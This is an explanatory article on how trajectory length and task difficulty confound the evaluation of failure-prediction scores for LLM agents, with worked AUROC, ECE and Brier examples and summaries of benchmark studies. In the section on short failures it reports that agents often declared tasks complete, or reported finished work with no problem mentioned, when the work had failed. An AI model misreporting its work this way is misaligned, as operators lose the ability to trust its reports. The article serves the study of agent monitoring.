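# Trajectory length and task difficulty as confounds in agent uncertainty scores

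## Agent runs, uncertainty scores and how they are graded

An agent uncertainty score estimates how likely an AI agent is to fail at its current task. The agent is a large language model (LLM) running in a loop. It chooses an action, such as a web search or an edit to a file, receives the result, and chooses again until it finishes or uses up its allowance. According to *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026), such a score is useful because failures cost money and are often discovered only at the end, and an early warning would let an operator stop the run, bring in a person or change the agent's strategy.

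Simpler facts about a run, such as its length, also predict failure, and an uncertainty score may do little more than repeat them. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) ran Qwen3.5-9B, a small open-weight model, 512 times through ALFWorld, a simulated household where the agent does chores, with at most 50 steps per run. At every step the agent gave its confidence in the action it was taking, and the researchers kept a running product of these confidences. When they compared a random step from a successful run with one from a failing run, the product was higher for the successful run 73.2% of the time, where chance would give 50%. A predictor that used only the number of steps taken so far ranked such pairs correctly 75.5% of the time, and the difference is within sampling error.

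Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, found the same thing after training a model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, specifically to state better confidences. On recorded runs, a predictor built from the step's position and the length of the agent's output scored higher by the same measure than the trained confidence in ALFWorld (78.7% against 68.1%) and in TextWorld, a set of text adventure games (85.5% against 72.2%). The trained confidence scored higher only in WebShop, a simulated online shop (85.0% against 79.9%).

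### What a run consists of

*Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives a short run on a question from BrowseComp, a benchmark of questions whose answers take persistent web searching to find. The agent had to name someone who was headmaster of a school in the 1940s to 1960s, taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. It searched for headmasters who became ambassadors (70% confident), reworded the query (65%), tried the Nobel Prize clue instead (60%) and then combined the clues (55%). That last search produced a lead, so the agent opened the Wikipedia page on Francis L. Bartels (85%), looked for a Nobel winner among his school's alumni (90%) and confirmed the answer (95%).

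A step is one action and the observation that follows it. A run is the complete attempt, from the first step to success, failure or cut-off, and papers also call it a trajectory, an episode or a rollout. The example run has a realised length of seven steps, which nobody knew until it ended. The step index, the number of steps taken so far, is known throughout the run. Most set-ups impose a step budget, after which the software cuts the run off; Li and colleagues allowed 80 tool calls. In a separate experiment on question answering, Lin and colleagues counted the twelve runs that never submitted an answer as failures.

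The outcome $Y$ is 1 if the run solved the task and 0 if it did not. The history $h_t$ is everything that has happened up to step $t$. A confidence score for the run should approximate $P(Y=1 \mid h_t)$, the probability that the run will succeed given its history, and an uncertainty score is the same quantity with the sign reversed. An agent's confidence in its current action is a different quantity, because a run can fail despite a sensible action or succeed despite a poor one. In the Bartels run, confidence was lowest at step 4, just before the useful lead, because the earlier scores were for search directions that the agent then abandoned.

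### Where the scores come from

The simplest method is to ask the agent how confident it is, which gives a stated (or verbalised) confidence. This takes almost no extra compute and works with any model, but Oh, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents*, object that stated confidence has no theoretical grounding and becomes inflated as the agent's context fills up. A second family of methods computes uncertainty from the probabilities the model assigns to tokens (word fragments) as it writes. Two such measures are the entropy of the next-token distribution, which is high when many continuations are about equally likely, and perplexity, which is high when the model gave its own text a low probability. The model already computes these probabilities when it generates text, but many commercial models do not expose them.

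Agreement scores compare the answers from several runs at the same task and treat disagreement as a sign of uncertainty. Li and colleagues used eight runs per task, which takes eight times the compute of a single run. Because the method needs finished answers, it cannot flag uncertainty during a first attempt. The score also describes the task, for that agent, at least as much as it describes any single attempt.

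Stated confidences and token probabilities arrive step by step, so a score for the whole run has to either combine them, by a mean, minimum or product, or use only the last value. This choice has a large effect on how run length influences the score. *TRACER* (2026) combines signals from both the agent's and the user's side of a dialogue into one risk score. Trained predictors are models fitted to runs with known outcomes. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (Zhang, Xiong and Wu, 2026) feeds 48 features of a finished run, mostly statistics of its token probabilities, into a logistic regression. One feature is the step count, which the paper describes as a proxy for task complexity, so some of the predictor's performance may come from length by design. Hathidara's approach, described above, trains the agent itself to state a confidence that matches the eventual outcome.

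### Three grades for the same five runs

Five invented runs are enough to show how researchers grade these scores. Each has a stated confidence $c$ and an outcome.

| Run | Confidence | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | success |
| B | 0.8 | failure |
| C | 0.7 | success |
| D | 0.4 | success |
| E | 0.2 | failure |

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the measure behind the percentages given earlier. In spite of the name, it amounts to a comparison of pairs:

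$$\text{AUROC} = P(c_i > c_j \mid Y_i = 1,\; Y_j = 0)$$

AUROC is the fraction of success-failure pairs in which the success has the higher confidence, with ties counting half. The three successes and two failures here form six pairs. A has higher confidence than both B and E, while C and D each have higher confidence than E but lower than B. Four of the six pairs count, so the AUROC is 0.67. A perfect ranking scores 1 and chance scores 0.5.

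Oh and colleagues tested stated confidence and two token-probability scores on τ²-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks, using GPT-4.1 and Kimi-K2.5. The AUROCs were between 0.47 and 0.69. Li and colleagues tested five open-weight models on web-research tasks. Confidence stated at the last step had a mean AUROC of 0.85, but at the halfway point no score averaged above 0.60.

Only the order of the scores affects AUROC. Halve all five confidences and it stays at 0.67, though the agent now claims a 45% chance on its safest run. Anyone who wants to read the number as a probability needs calibration, meaning that of the runs given 70%, about 70% succeed. The expected calibration error (ECE) measures the departure from this. One sorts the $n$ runs into bins by confidence and averages the gap between mean confidence $\bar c_m$ and success rate $\bar Y_m$ in each bin, weighting by the number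 of runs $n_m$ in it:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{n}\,\bigl|\bar Y_m - \bar c_m\bigr|$$

With two bins split at 0.5, the upper bin holds A, B and C, with a mean confidence of 0.80 and a success rate of 0.67. The lower bin holds D and E, with a mean confidence of 0.30 and a success rate of 0.50. Each bin has a weighted gap of 0.08, so the ECE is 0.16. With ten bins, each run has its own bin, and the ECE of the same confidences rises to 0.40. Using only five runs exaggerates the effect, but it persists in real data. Lin and colleagues warn that binned ECE is too high in small groups and that the choice of bins can change which method looks best.

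The Brier score, which uses no bins, is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (c_i - Y_i)^2$. Lower scores are better. For the five runs, the squared errors are 0.01, 0.64, 0.09, 0.36 and 0.04, which average 0.228. Reporting the true probability gives the best expected score, which is why Hathidara could use a form of the Brier score as a training reward.

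If all five confidences are replaced with 0.6, the share of the runs that succeeded, every run falls into one bin and mean confidence equals the success rate. The ECE is then exactly 0, the best possible score, even though the forecast gives every run the same number. The Brier score is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, hardly worse than before, and AUROC drops to 0.5 because every pair is a tie.

A confidence score can be well calibrated on average and still fail to separate successes from failures. Lin and colleagues ran Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in ALFWorld, and its stated chance of success had an AUROC of 0.293, well below chance, so higher confidence went with failure. They then recalibrated it with isotonic regression, which maps stated confidences to observed success rates and can merge different confidences but cannot reverse their order. Because the order was wrong, the regression merged almost all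 of them. The ECE fell below 0.001, the Brier score came to 0.098 and the AUROC to 0.498. A constant forecast of 0.110 would get about the same scores. That is the success rate when every step of every run counts as one prediction. The agent solved 31.7% of its runs, but the rate per step is lower because failing runs are longer and contribute more steps. Hathidara acknowledges a similar effect in live training in ALFWorld, where ECE fell from 0.419 to between 0.053 and 0.115. Much of that drop came from the agent lowering its confidence towards a base rate of 5.7% per step.

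### When length explains both the score and the failure

A constant forecast is easy to catch, because its AUROC gives it away. Confounds are harder. A confound is a third factor related to both the score and the outcome, which can make the score look informative when it adds nothing of its own. Lin and colleagues state the worry formally. Let $L$ stand for length. If $c$ and $Y$ both depend on $L$, the AUROC can be high even though

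$$c \perp Y \mid L,$$

that is, even though the score is independent of the outcome once the length is known.

Suppose an agent makes 100 short runs, of which 80 succeed, and 100 long runs, of which 20 succeed. A score assigns 0.8 to every short run and 0.2 to every long run. Of the 10,000 pairs of a success and a failure, the score ranks 6,400 correctly and 400 wrongly, and ties on the other 3,200, which gives an AUROC of 0.80. Its ECE is 0, and its Brier score is 0.16, against 0.25 for a constant forecast of 0.5. The score does well on all three measures, but it ties on every pair of runs of the same length, so it can't help identify which 20 of the short runs fail. A score computed from the model's internal states would be no more useful for comparing runs of the same length if it varied with length and was otherwise random.

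Researchers first found the problem in single answers. In *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) studied uncertainty scores for question answering, including the probability of the whole answer. That probability is a product of terms below 1, so longer answers look more uncertain. Some popular automatic measures of correctness also favoured short answers. When both biases were present, answer length alone performed competitively as an uncertainty score, but it dropped to last place when another language model judged correctness instead.

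The solution there was a better label. With agents, the label is often sound and length does correlate with failure. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (2025) compared three coding agents and found that failed runs took more steps than successful ones for all three. A score that tracks length is therefore using legitimate information and can correctly predict which runs will fail. But a simple step count provides the same information, so the score is only useful if it adds something beyond length. The same reasoning applies to task difficulty, the probability that a given agent fails an attempt at the task. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues show that a predictor that never looks at the run can rank runs well by recognising which tasks are hard.

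Hathidara lists three reasons why a confidence score can rank runs correctly: the task is easy, the attempt is going well, or the run is near its end. Only the second concerns the agent's behavior in the current attempt. Isolating it requires testing whether the score beats trivial predictors such as step index or task category, and then whether it distinguishes successful from failing attempts at the same task. Early evidence on distinguishing attempts at the same task is mixed. In *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026), stated confidence separated correct from incorrect attempts with question difficulty held constant, with an average AUROC of 0.74 across nine benchmarks and four models, but Hathidara's live training in ALFWorld brought no detectable gain in distinguishing attempts at the same task. If the score is to be used as a probability, its calibration must also be checked separately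 at each horizon, such as step 5 and step 45, because an agent can be underconfident early in its runs and overconfident late, and these errors partly cancel in a pooled average.

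## Why long runs tend to fail, and when they do not

In most collections of agent runs that researchers have studied, the failed runs are longer than the successful ones. One reason is that hard tasks take more steps and agents fail them more often. Another is that evaluators usually score a run as a failure if it reaches its step limit before finishing. Finally, an agent that has made an error may loop, backtrack or spend further steps repairing the damage.

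A run can take extra steps because the task is hard or because the agent made a mistake. Only the steps caused by mistakes are evidence that the attempt went wrong, since a good attempt at a hard task would need the extra steps too. Cut-offs can happen for either reason, because some runs reach the step limit on long tasks and others reach it after wasting steps. A step count combines all of these cases, so removing the influence of length altogether would also remove some real evidence of failure.

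### Two test beds

Lin and colleagues provide two sets of runs in which these effects can be partly separated. The shorter runs come from HotpotQA, a set of questions that each require facts from two Wikipedia articles. The agent was Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model, in a ReAct loop, which alternates written reasoning with actions. It could search for an article by title or submit an answer, within a limit of six steps. It attempted 300 questions once each and got 65.7% right.

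Two-thirds of the runs (201) took exactly three steps, and 77.1% of those succeeded. Of the 15 runs that reached the sixth step, 13.3% succeeded. The paper also gives the number of runs that reached each step and their success rate, which is enough to calculate the rates for the other lengths and check whether the decline is as steady as these two figures suggest.

| Steps in the run | Runs | Successes | Success rate |
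|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| 2 | 43 | 23 | 53% |
| 3 | 201 | 155 | 77% |
| 4 | 26 | 11 | 42% |
| 5 | 14 | 6 | 43% |
| 6 | 15 | 2 | 13% |

The two-step runs did worse than the three-step runs. An agent that finishes in two steps has searched only once for a question that needs two articles, so many of these failures are probably premature answers. Much of the drop at step six comes from the scoring rule, which counts the twelve runs without a submitted answer as failures. An agent with only these two actions would normally end without an answer because it ran out of steps. If all twelve are among the 15 six-step runs, the other three answered at the sixth step, and two of them were right. Nobody knows how the twelve would have done with more steps.

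The longer runs are the 512 that Qwen3.5-9B made in ALFWorld, with a budget of 50 steps each. They cover 134 games, with about 3.8 attempts at each. Lin and colleagues sampled the model's output with some randomness, so attempts at the same game differ, and one can compare a success with a failure on the same task. The HotpotQA runs do not allow this comparison because each question has only one run.

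The average ALFWorld run took 33.5 steps and 51.4% of runs succeeded. On the easiest type of chore, runs averaged 16.3 steps and 96.7% succeeded. On the hardest, they averaged 46.1 steps and 13.5% succeeded. It is tempting to conclude that hard chores take 30 more steps, but failed runs in ALFWorld tend to continue towards the limit, and they make up most of the runs on the hardest type. Suppose every failure used all 50 steps. The successful runs must then have averaged about 15 steps on the easiest type and about 21 on the hardest:

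$$\frac{16.3 - 0.033 \times 50}{0.967} \approx 15, \qquad \frac{46.1 - 0.865 \times 50}{0.135} \approx 21$$

The second figure depends on the assumption, and would be about 27 if failures averaged 49 steps. Either way, most of the 30-step gap comes from failed runs that continued to the limit, so a different limit would have produced a different gap.

Some tasks need more steps. *BABA-Bench* (2026), which tests agents that act on behalf of patients, found that the length of a checked solution predicted a scenario's difficulty better than the benchmark's own difficulty score. This correlation is based on only 47 scenarios, and the difficulty score includes some of the same counts.

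### Errors that use up the budget

ALFWorld comes with a hand-coded expert planner that can work out how many steps remain to the goal from any state. Lin and colleagues counted a step as an error if it made the remaining plan longer. For Qwen3.5-9B, 201 runs contained at least one error, and the first came on average 35% of the way through the run. The remaining plan later returned to its earlier length in about 60% of these runs, but only 10% succeeded. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct made its first error earlier, 20% of the way through, and then recovered in 63% of cases and succeeded in 8%. Lin and colleagues conclude that these runs fail because the agent uses up its step budget undoing the damage. The agent therefore reaches the cut-off because of its own earlier mistake.

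Some failures do not fit that account. The totals imply that Qwen3.5-9B failed 249 runs, about 68 of them without a single step that took it further from the goal. In those runs it seems to have stalled, taking harmless steps that did not finish the chore.

*Proof of Time* (2026), a benchmark of judgements about scientific ideas, also links looping to reaching the message limit. Looping was the largest cause of incomplete runs, and in some of them the agent used up its messages on repeated searches and debugging. Repetition is a weaker sign of failure than this suggests, though, because *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) found that agents retried the same failed tool after about 47% of errors whether or not the run eventually succeeded.

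Raising the budget directly tests how many failures it causes. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, did this for written reasoning on mathematics problems, with no tools or environment. Two small models made fresh attempts with budgets from 1,024 to 8,192 tokens, and Bulut left out problems that a model could solve almost at once. As the budget grew, the share solved rose from 0% to 79% for Ministral-3 3B but stayed at 10–12% for Gemma-4 E4B. Ministral's failures at the small budget were mostly due to too few tokens, while Gemma's were mostly beyond its ability, at least up to 8,192 tokens. Runs under a single fixed budget would not show this difference. *Adaptive Consistency Graph for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) likewise cautions that an agent's run length reflects both the task and the agent's behaviour, so a link between length and failure does not show that a higher limit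 would help.

### Coding agents

The largest body of evidence on run length comes from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bug reports from open-source Python projects. The agent edits the code and succeeds if hidden tests pass. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* compared OpenHands, SWE-agent and Prometheus on two subsets, SWE-bench Lite and the human-checked SWE-bench Verified. The run counts below come from its analysis of which code the agents edited.

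| Agent and subset | Successes / failures | Mean steps, successes | Mean steps, failures | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands, Lite | 124 / 173 | 61.0 | 79.9 | +31.0% |
| OpenHands, Verified | 265 / 228 | 54.1 | 98.6 | +82.5% |
| SWE-agent, Lite | 170 / 129 | 158.4 | 178.3 | +12.6% |
| SWE-agent, Verified | 333 / 167 | 152.0 | 180.1 | +18.5% |
| Prometheus, Lite | 75 / 200 | 87.2 | 136.5 | +56.6% |
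| Prometheus, Verified | 191 / 155 | 146.6 | 220.9 | +50.7% |

The study counted each thought, action and result as a separate step, so these lengths are not comparable with those from ALFWorld. Failed runs are longer in every row, by between an eighth and four-fifths. The ranges overlap almost completely for OpenHands on Lite, where successful runs took 15 to 297 steps and failed runs took 12 to 296. Failed runs also vary more in length, most of all for Prometheus on Lite, where the standard deviation is 101 steps for failures and 35 for successes. The study infers two kinds of failure, one that ends fairly quickly and one that drags on unpredictably.

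One of its case studies shows how error and cut-off combine. Pylint, a tool that checks Python code, had a bug that made it ignore the user's exclusion settings when it searched folders recursively. Prometheus hit a recursion limit while trying to reproduce the bug. It then correctly identified the cause from the code alone, but kept collecting information about the configuration options until it hit another limit, and never wrote a fix.

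Token counts exaggerate differences in length. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026), a study of 35 releases of coding-agent software, found that solved tasks took 7.2 tool calls and 258,700 tokens on average, against 12.95 calls and 697,700 tokens for unsolved ones. That is 1.8 times as many calls but 2.7 times as many tokens. The reason is that the software sends the whole conversation back to the model at every turn. If the opening prompt has $P$ tokens and each turn adds $a$ more, then $n$ turns cost roughly

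$$nP + a\,\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

tokens. The first part grows in proportion to the number of turns and the second part grows with its square. If turns keep pace with tool calls, the token ratio should lie between 1.8 and about 3.5, as it does.

### Holding the agent or the task fixed

All of these comparisons mix easy tasks with hard ones. Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026), in *Beyond Resolution Rates*, had enough data to control for task difficulty. They used 9,374 runs by 19 agents, and nearly all the agents attempted all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. They first compared each agent's failed runs with its successful ones. Failed runs were longer for all 19 agents, by 14.0% to 111.9%. Every agent also took more steps on the tasks that fewer agents solved, so difficulty could account for at least part of the gap.

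They then compared runs on the same task, using the 416 tasks that some agents solved and others did not, and the result reversed. Agents that solved a task took 44.0 steps on average, compared with 39.6 for agents that failed it. The successful runs were longer on 263 of the 416 tasks (63%).

Mehtiyev and Assunção correctly read this as evidence that difficulty confounds the usual link between length and failure. It does not show that a given agent does better when it takes more steps, because they compare different agents, and some agents are both more capable and more thorough. Suppose ten thorough agents each take 50 steps and seven of them solve a task, while ten hasty agents each take 30 steps and three of them solve it. The ten successful runs average 44 steps and the ten failed runs average 36, although no agent's chances depended on the length of its own run. The data give some support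 to this explanation, since agents that read more code before their first edit solved more tasks, as did agents that spent a larger share of their steps on testing.

Isolating the effect of an attempt's length requires keeping both the agent and the task the same. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to this. The researchers ran eight models four times each on every SWE-bench Verified problem, all within OpenHands, and measured tokens instead of steps. Across problems, they found the familiar pattern of lower accuracy where runs used more tokens. They then ranked each model's four runs at the same problem by token use. Accuracy rose modestly from the lowest-token run to the next and then levelled off, so the runs that used the most tokens were no less accurate than those that used the fewest.

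Runs that used more tokens contained more repeated views and edits of the same file, as one would expect from an agent that is making no progress, but they were no less accurate than shorter runs on the same problem. On average, the run with the most tokens used only about twice as many as the run with the fewest, so this comparison is weak evidence about extreme cases.

Bai and colleagues also compared the 100 problems that no model solved with the 230 that every model solved. Models generally used more tokens on the unsolved problems, but the increase was less than half a million for GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 and about two million for Kimi-K2. The researchers suggest that models lack a reliable way to recognise a problem they cannot solve and stop. Comparing repeated attempts at the same task cannot always explain why failing runs are longer. In *EvoCode-Bench* (2026), agents change the same code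 over many rounds. Failing attempts produced more output than passing ones at the same round, but the paper cautions that messier code may cause both the failure and the extra effort.

### Short failures and uniform runs

Agents also fail by stopping too soon. In *DevicesWorld* (2026), where agents carry out tasks across several devices, the agent wrongly declared the task complete in 58.3% of failed runs and exhausted its budget in the other 41.7%. Exhausting the budget accounted for 61.9% of Qwen3.7-Plus's failures but only 25.0% of GPT-5.5's.

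In *BABA-Bench*, 744 of 1,053 incomplete runs ended because the agent stopped with required work still open, and only 219 reached the limit of 150 actions. Yet the model Inkling used all 150 actions in 54% of its runs. In *Multi-step SWE* (2026), where agents build on their own code through successive stages of a project, only 12% of failed stages came within five minutes of the time limit. In 52% of all failed stages, the agent reported the work as complete and mentioned no problem. One agent, running DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, saw its program return "not a number" where the documentation called for zero. It accepted the result because the previous release did the same, and stopped with more than three hours left.

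The rules of a benchmark can also make failures short. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) collected 1,000 runs on tasks from four benchmarks, and failed runs were longer than successful ones in three of them. The exception was BFCL, which tests whether a model calls software functions correctly. BFCL ends a round as soon as the model does anything other than call a tool, so an agent that does this by mistake gets a short run. Time limits can have a similar effect on token counts. In *SREGym* (2026), where agents diagnose and repair faults in running software, an agent called Stratus often timed out and used fewer tokens when the researchers added misleading signals, even though these made the task harder.

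Length cannot separate successes from failures when all runs are nearly the same length. Lin and colleagues repeated their HotpotQA experiment with Gemini 3.1 Pro, a stronger commercial model. It answered 71.7% of the questions correctly in an average of 2.7 steps, and the runs were so uniform in length that the step index gave almost no information about the outcome.

Run length can also vary greatly between models on the same tasks. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta (2026) ran four models on 50 SWE-bench Verified tasks, five times each, with the same simple software around each model. GPT-5 averaged 10.5 steps, Llama 3.1 70B 27.9, Claude Sonnet 4.5 53.3 and Gemini 3 Pro 81.8. A 50-step budget would therefore cut off an average run by Claude or Gemini but leave almost 40 steps unused in an average GPT-5 run. On HotpotQA the same models averaged between 4.2 and 5.4 steps. Success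 did not consistently rise or fall with run length. On the ten SWE-bench tasks for which Mehta gives success rates, Claude solved 58%, GPT-5 solved 32%, and Llama, whose average run length was between theirs, solved 4%, though ten tasks are too few to rank the models.

Run length varies with the agent's software, even on the same questions. Mehta's HotpotQA agent had separate tools for finding an article and reading it, and Gemini 3 Pro took 5.4 steps per question with them. Gemini 3.1 Pro took half as many with the tools that Lin and colleagues supplied, although the change of model may explain part of the difference. The sign and strength of the link between length and failure therefore have to be measured for each combination of agent, task set and budget. This requires a table of success by length, like the one for HotpotQA, that counts runs that hit the limit separately from runs that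 the agent ended itself. A new table is needed whenever the model, the tools or the limit changes.

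## How run length gets into an uncertainty score

Some rules for combining step scores into a run score depend on the number of steps as well as the scores themselves. When failed runs are longer than successful ones, such a rule ranks runs better than chance even if the step scores are meaningless.

### Combining step scores that are pure noise

Suppose that every successful run takes 5 steps, every failed run takes 20, and each step gets a random uncertainty between 0 and 1, regardless of what the agent did. The two kinds of run then differ only in their number of steps. If a rule combines a run's step uncertainties into one score, its AUROC is the chance that a random failed run scores higher than a random successful one.

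For the maximum, put the 25 numbers from one failed run and one successful run in a single pile. Each is equally likely to be the largest, and 20 of them belong to the failed run, so the AUROC is 20/25 = 0.80. Integration gives the same answer. The chance that all five numbers in the successful run fall below $x$ is $x^5$, and the maximum of the other twenty has density $20x^{19}$, so

$$\int_0^1 x^5 \cdot 20x^{19}\,dx = \frac{20}{25} = 0.80.$$

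For a failed run of $m$ steps and a successful run of $n$, the result is $m/(m+n)$. Only the order of the step scores matters, so the formula holds for any continuous distribution. It also holds for the minimum step confidence, which is the maximum uncertainty with the sign reversed.

The product of step confidences does even better. The negative logarithm of a uniform random number behaves like the waiting time for a random event, so the product is higher for the successful run whenever 5 events in one stream arrive before 20 in another stream with the same average rate. That is the chance of at least 5 heads in 24 tosses of a fair coin:

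$$1 - \frac{1 + 24 + 276 + 2024 + 10626}{2^{24}} \approx 0.999.$$

The sum of uncertainties separates the groups almost perfectly, averaging 10 for failed runs and 2.5 for successful ones. The mean does not separate them, because it is centred on 0.5 at either length. Neither does the last step's uncertainty, which is a single random number in both cases.

| Rule | AUROC, random step scores | AUROC, every step scored the same |
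|---|---|---|
| Sum of uncertainties | above 0.999 | 1.00 |
| Product of confidences | 0.999 | 1.00 |
| Maximum uncertainty | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Root mean square | about 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Mean | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Last step | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The right-hand column shows the results when the agent reports the same confidence, say 95%, at every step. The sum and the product then depend only on the number of steps. The maximum ties on every pair, because length affects it only when uncertainty varies between steps and a longer run has more chances to include an extreme value.

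The mean can still depend on length when its AUROC is 0.50, because means of 20 numbers cluster more tightly than means of 5. An operator who flagged every run with a mean uncertainty above 0.7 would flag about 6% of the successful runs in this example and about 0.1% of the failed ones.

Taking the product makes sense when a task consists of independent subgoals that must all succeed, because the probability of success is then exactly the product of their probabilities. With a 95% chance at each subgoal, the agent completes 5 of them 77% of the time and 20 of them 36% of the time, so the score should depend on length. Zhang and colleagues use this model to explain why confidence at the last step tends to be too high. The product can't exceed the probability of the weakest subgoal, which usually isn't the last step. But agent steps are often not subgoals. An extra search that finds nothing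 lowers the product as much as a necessary step does, and an agent can undo a mistake and still succeed.

Run length helps a rule more when successes and failures differ more in length. Most of the HotpotQA runs in the previous section took three steps whether they succeeded or failed, and applying $m/(m+n)$ to every success-failure pair gives the maximum of random numbers an AUROC of only 0.52. In the ALFWorld runs by Qwen3.5-9B, if every failure used all 50 steps, the successes averaged about 18 steps, and the maximum of random numbers would reach an AUROC of about 50/68, or 0.74.

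Step scores can also drift during a run, which makes even the mean and the last-step score depend on run length. Adding 0.01 per step to the random uncertainties in the example raises the AUROC of the mean from 0.50 to about 0.70, and that of the last step to 0.64. If the drift is reversed, as when an agent's stated confidence inflates with a growing context, the AUROCs fall to 0.30 and 0.36, and long runs look safer than short ones.

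### Published scores for whole runs

*SAUP* (2024) combines step uncertainties using weights that reflect the agent's situation at each step. *UProp* (Duan, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2025) reports that *SAUP* learns these weights with a hidden Markov model, which treats the run as a sequence of unobserved states. A weighted combination grows with the number of steps unless the rule divides by the total weight or the step count. Even then, the score can still depend on length if the weights tend to rise or fall during a run. *SAUP* acknowledges that its learned weights need hand-labelled examples, which are costly and can be wrong. It also acknowledges that the method relies on accurate uncertainty at each step, which a step score that drifts with the step index does not provide.

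*TRACER* assumes that a few critical episodes cause a run to fail, while uncertainty elsewhere may be normal. It therefore concentrates on the worst steps, and its ablations (tests that remove or replace one component) favour an aggregation based on the maximum. The maximum may do better than an average because it picks out the decisive breakdown, as intended, or because it also contains information about length. To separate these explanations, one could shuffle the step scores at random across all runs, keep each run's length, and recompute the AUROC. Any AUROC above 0.50 after shuffling would come from length. In the noise example, the AUROC would stay at 0.80.

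Averaging a fixed number of the worst steps does not avoid the problem. With random step scores, the mean of the worst three steps averages 0.67 in a 5-step run and 0.90 in a 20-step run. Averaging a fixed share of the steps, such as the worst fifth, works better. That is one step in the short run and four in the long one, and it lowers the AUROC to about 0.55.

Duan and colleagues treat length as a problem to be solved. They divide the uncertainty of a decision into an intrinsic part, which is how much the agent's choice varies given everything before it, and an extrinsic part, which the decision inherits from earlier choices:

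$$H(y_t \mid x) = H(y_t \mid y_{1:t-1}, x) + \sum_{i=1}^{t-1} I(y_t; y_i \mid y_{i+1:t-1}, x)$$

Here $x$ is the task, $y_t$ is the decision at step $t$, $H$ is entropy, and $I$ is mutual information, the amount that knowing one decision reduces uncertainty about another. Each step adds one term for every earlier step, so a 5-step run has 10 such terms and a 20-step run has 190.

The method cannot compute the terms exactly, so it samples ten runs per task and ten alternative decisions at each step, then estimates the inherited uncertainty from how much the sampled actions differ as text. A step where all the alternatives agree is meant to pass on no uncertainty, but in the formula as printed, a constant in the similarity function makes each inherited term about 6.9 even when all ten samples are identical. Unless the code rescales these terms, an agent whose samples always agree would still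 accumulate uncertainty with every step.

Duan and colleagues call this effect "Step Length Bias" and correct for it by dividing by a second sum. Writing $I_t$ and $E_t$ for the intrinsic and extrinsic parts at step $t$, the score for a run becomes

$$\frac{\sum_t (I_t + E_t)}{\sum_t (1 + E_t/I_t)}.$$

Since $I_t + E_t = I_t(1 + E_t/I_t)$, this is a weighted average of the intrinsic parts, with weights $1 + E_t/I_t$. It can never exceed the largest intrinsic uncertainty, however long the run. Length now affects the score only through the weights, which is a much weaker effect. But for a given $E_t$, the weights are largest where the agent was most certain. Take two steps with intrinsic uncertainties of 0.1 and 1.0, each with an extrinsic part of 1.0. The ordinary mean of the intrinsic parts is 0.55, but the weighted average is 0.24 because the uncertain step counts for less.

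Across five models, this score had an average AUROC of 0.771 on Linux command-line tasks and 0.628 on StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions that need several facts. The best existing method, averaged over steps, scored 0.748 and 0.593. Duan and colleagues do not report a step-count baseline or a version of their score without the length correction. The baselines they do report use a mean or a root mean square, which carry little information about length unless the step scores drift. It is therefore unclear whether the gain of two to four points comes from inherited uncertainty or from length entering through the weights.

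Holistic Trajectory Calibration, the trained predictor from Zhang and colleagues, uses the step count as one of its 48 features. Nineteen features describe how confidence changes between steps, 14 describe the first and last steps, 10 describe stability, and 5 describe the run's structure. The structural features are the step count divided by ten, the token counts of the first and last steps, and the mean and standard deviation of tokens per step.

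Zhang and colleagues pooled 3,446 runs from seven question-answering and reasoning benchmarks and trained the predictor on different groups of features. This ablation comes close to a baseline that uses the step count alone, which they did not include.

| Features | Number | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure only | 5 | 0.783 | 0.173 |
| Everything except structure | 43 | 0.842 | 0.148 |
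| All | 48 | 0.843 | 0.147 |

The five length and token-count features reach an AUROC of 0.783 without any information about the model's confidence. Some of that may come from the features indicating which benchmark a run belongs to, since the pooled benchmarks differ in difficulty. Adding the five features to the other 43 improves AUROC by 0.001, far less than its standard deviation of about 0.013.

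Several of the other 43 features depend on length by definition. Two record the largest rise and the largest fall in confidence between steps, and both tend to be more extreme in longer runs. Every feature that compares steps is set to zero when a run has only one step. The entropy features depend on the number of tokens in a step. For each step, the method rescales the token confidences to sum to 1 and takes the entropy of the result. If $n$ tokens have equal confidence, this entropy is $\log n$, or 3.9 for 50 tokens and 6.2 for 500. The average of this entropy over steps was the feature that appeared most often among the five most important. A model trained on the 43 features can therefore recover much of the information in the structural features, so the ablation can't show how well the predictor would do without length.

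### Length as a detector for single answers

The same arithmetic applies inside a single answer, where the steps are tokens. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) tested how well length alone detects hallucinations, meaning fluent but false answers. It used two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct, on three sets of factual questions, and GPT-4o-mini judged correctness. For each question, the models wrote one main answer and ten more with more randomness. The table gives AUROCs averaged over the three sets.

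| Predictor | Llama | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.784 | 0.635 |
| Length-normalised entropy | 0.759 | 0.659 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.773 | 0.732 |
| Eigenscore | 0.747 | 0.694 |
| Length of one answer | 0.671 | 0.693 |
| Mean length of the sampled answers | 0.721 | 0.713 |
| Standard deviation of their lengths | 0.751 | 0.610 |

Semantic entropy groups the sampled answers by meaning and measures how widely they are spread across the groups. Eigenscore measures the variation in the model's internal representations of the answers. On Mistral, mean length beat every detector in the table except semantic entropy. On Llama, the best length measure came within 0.033 of the best detector. However, no length measure worked well on both models.

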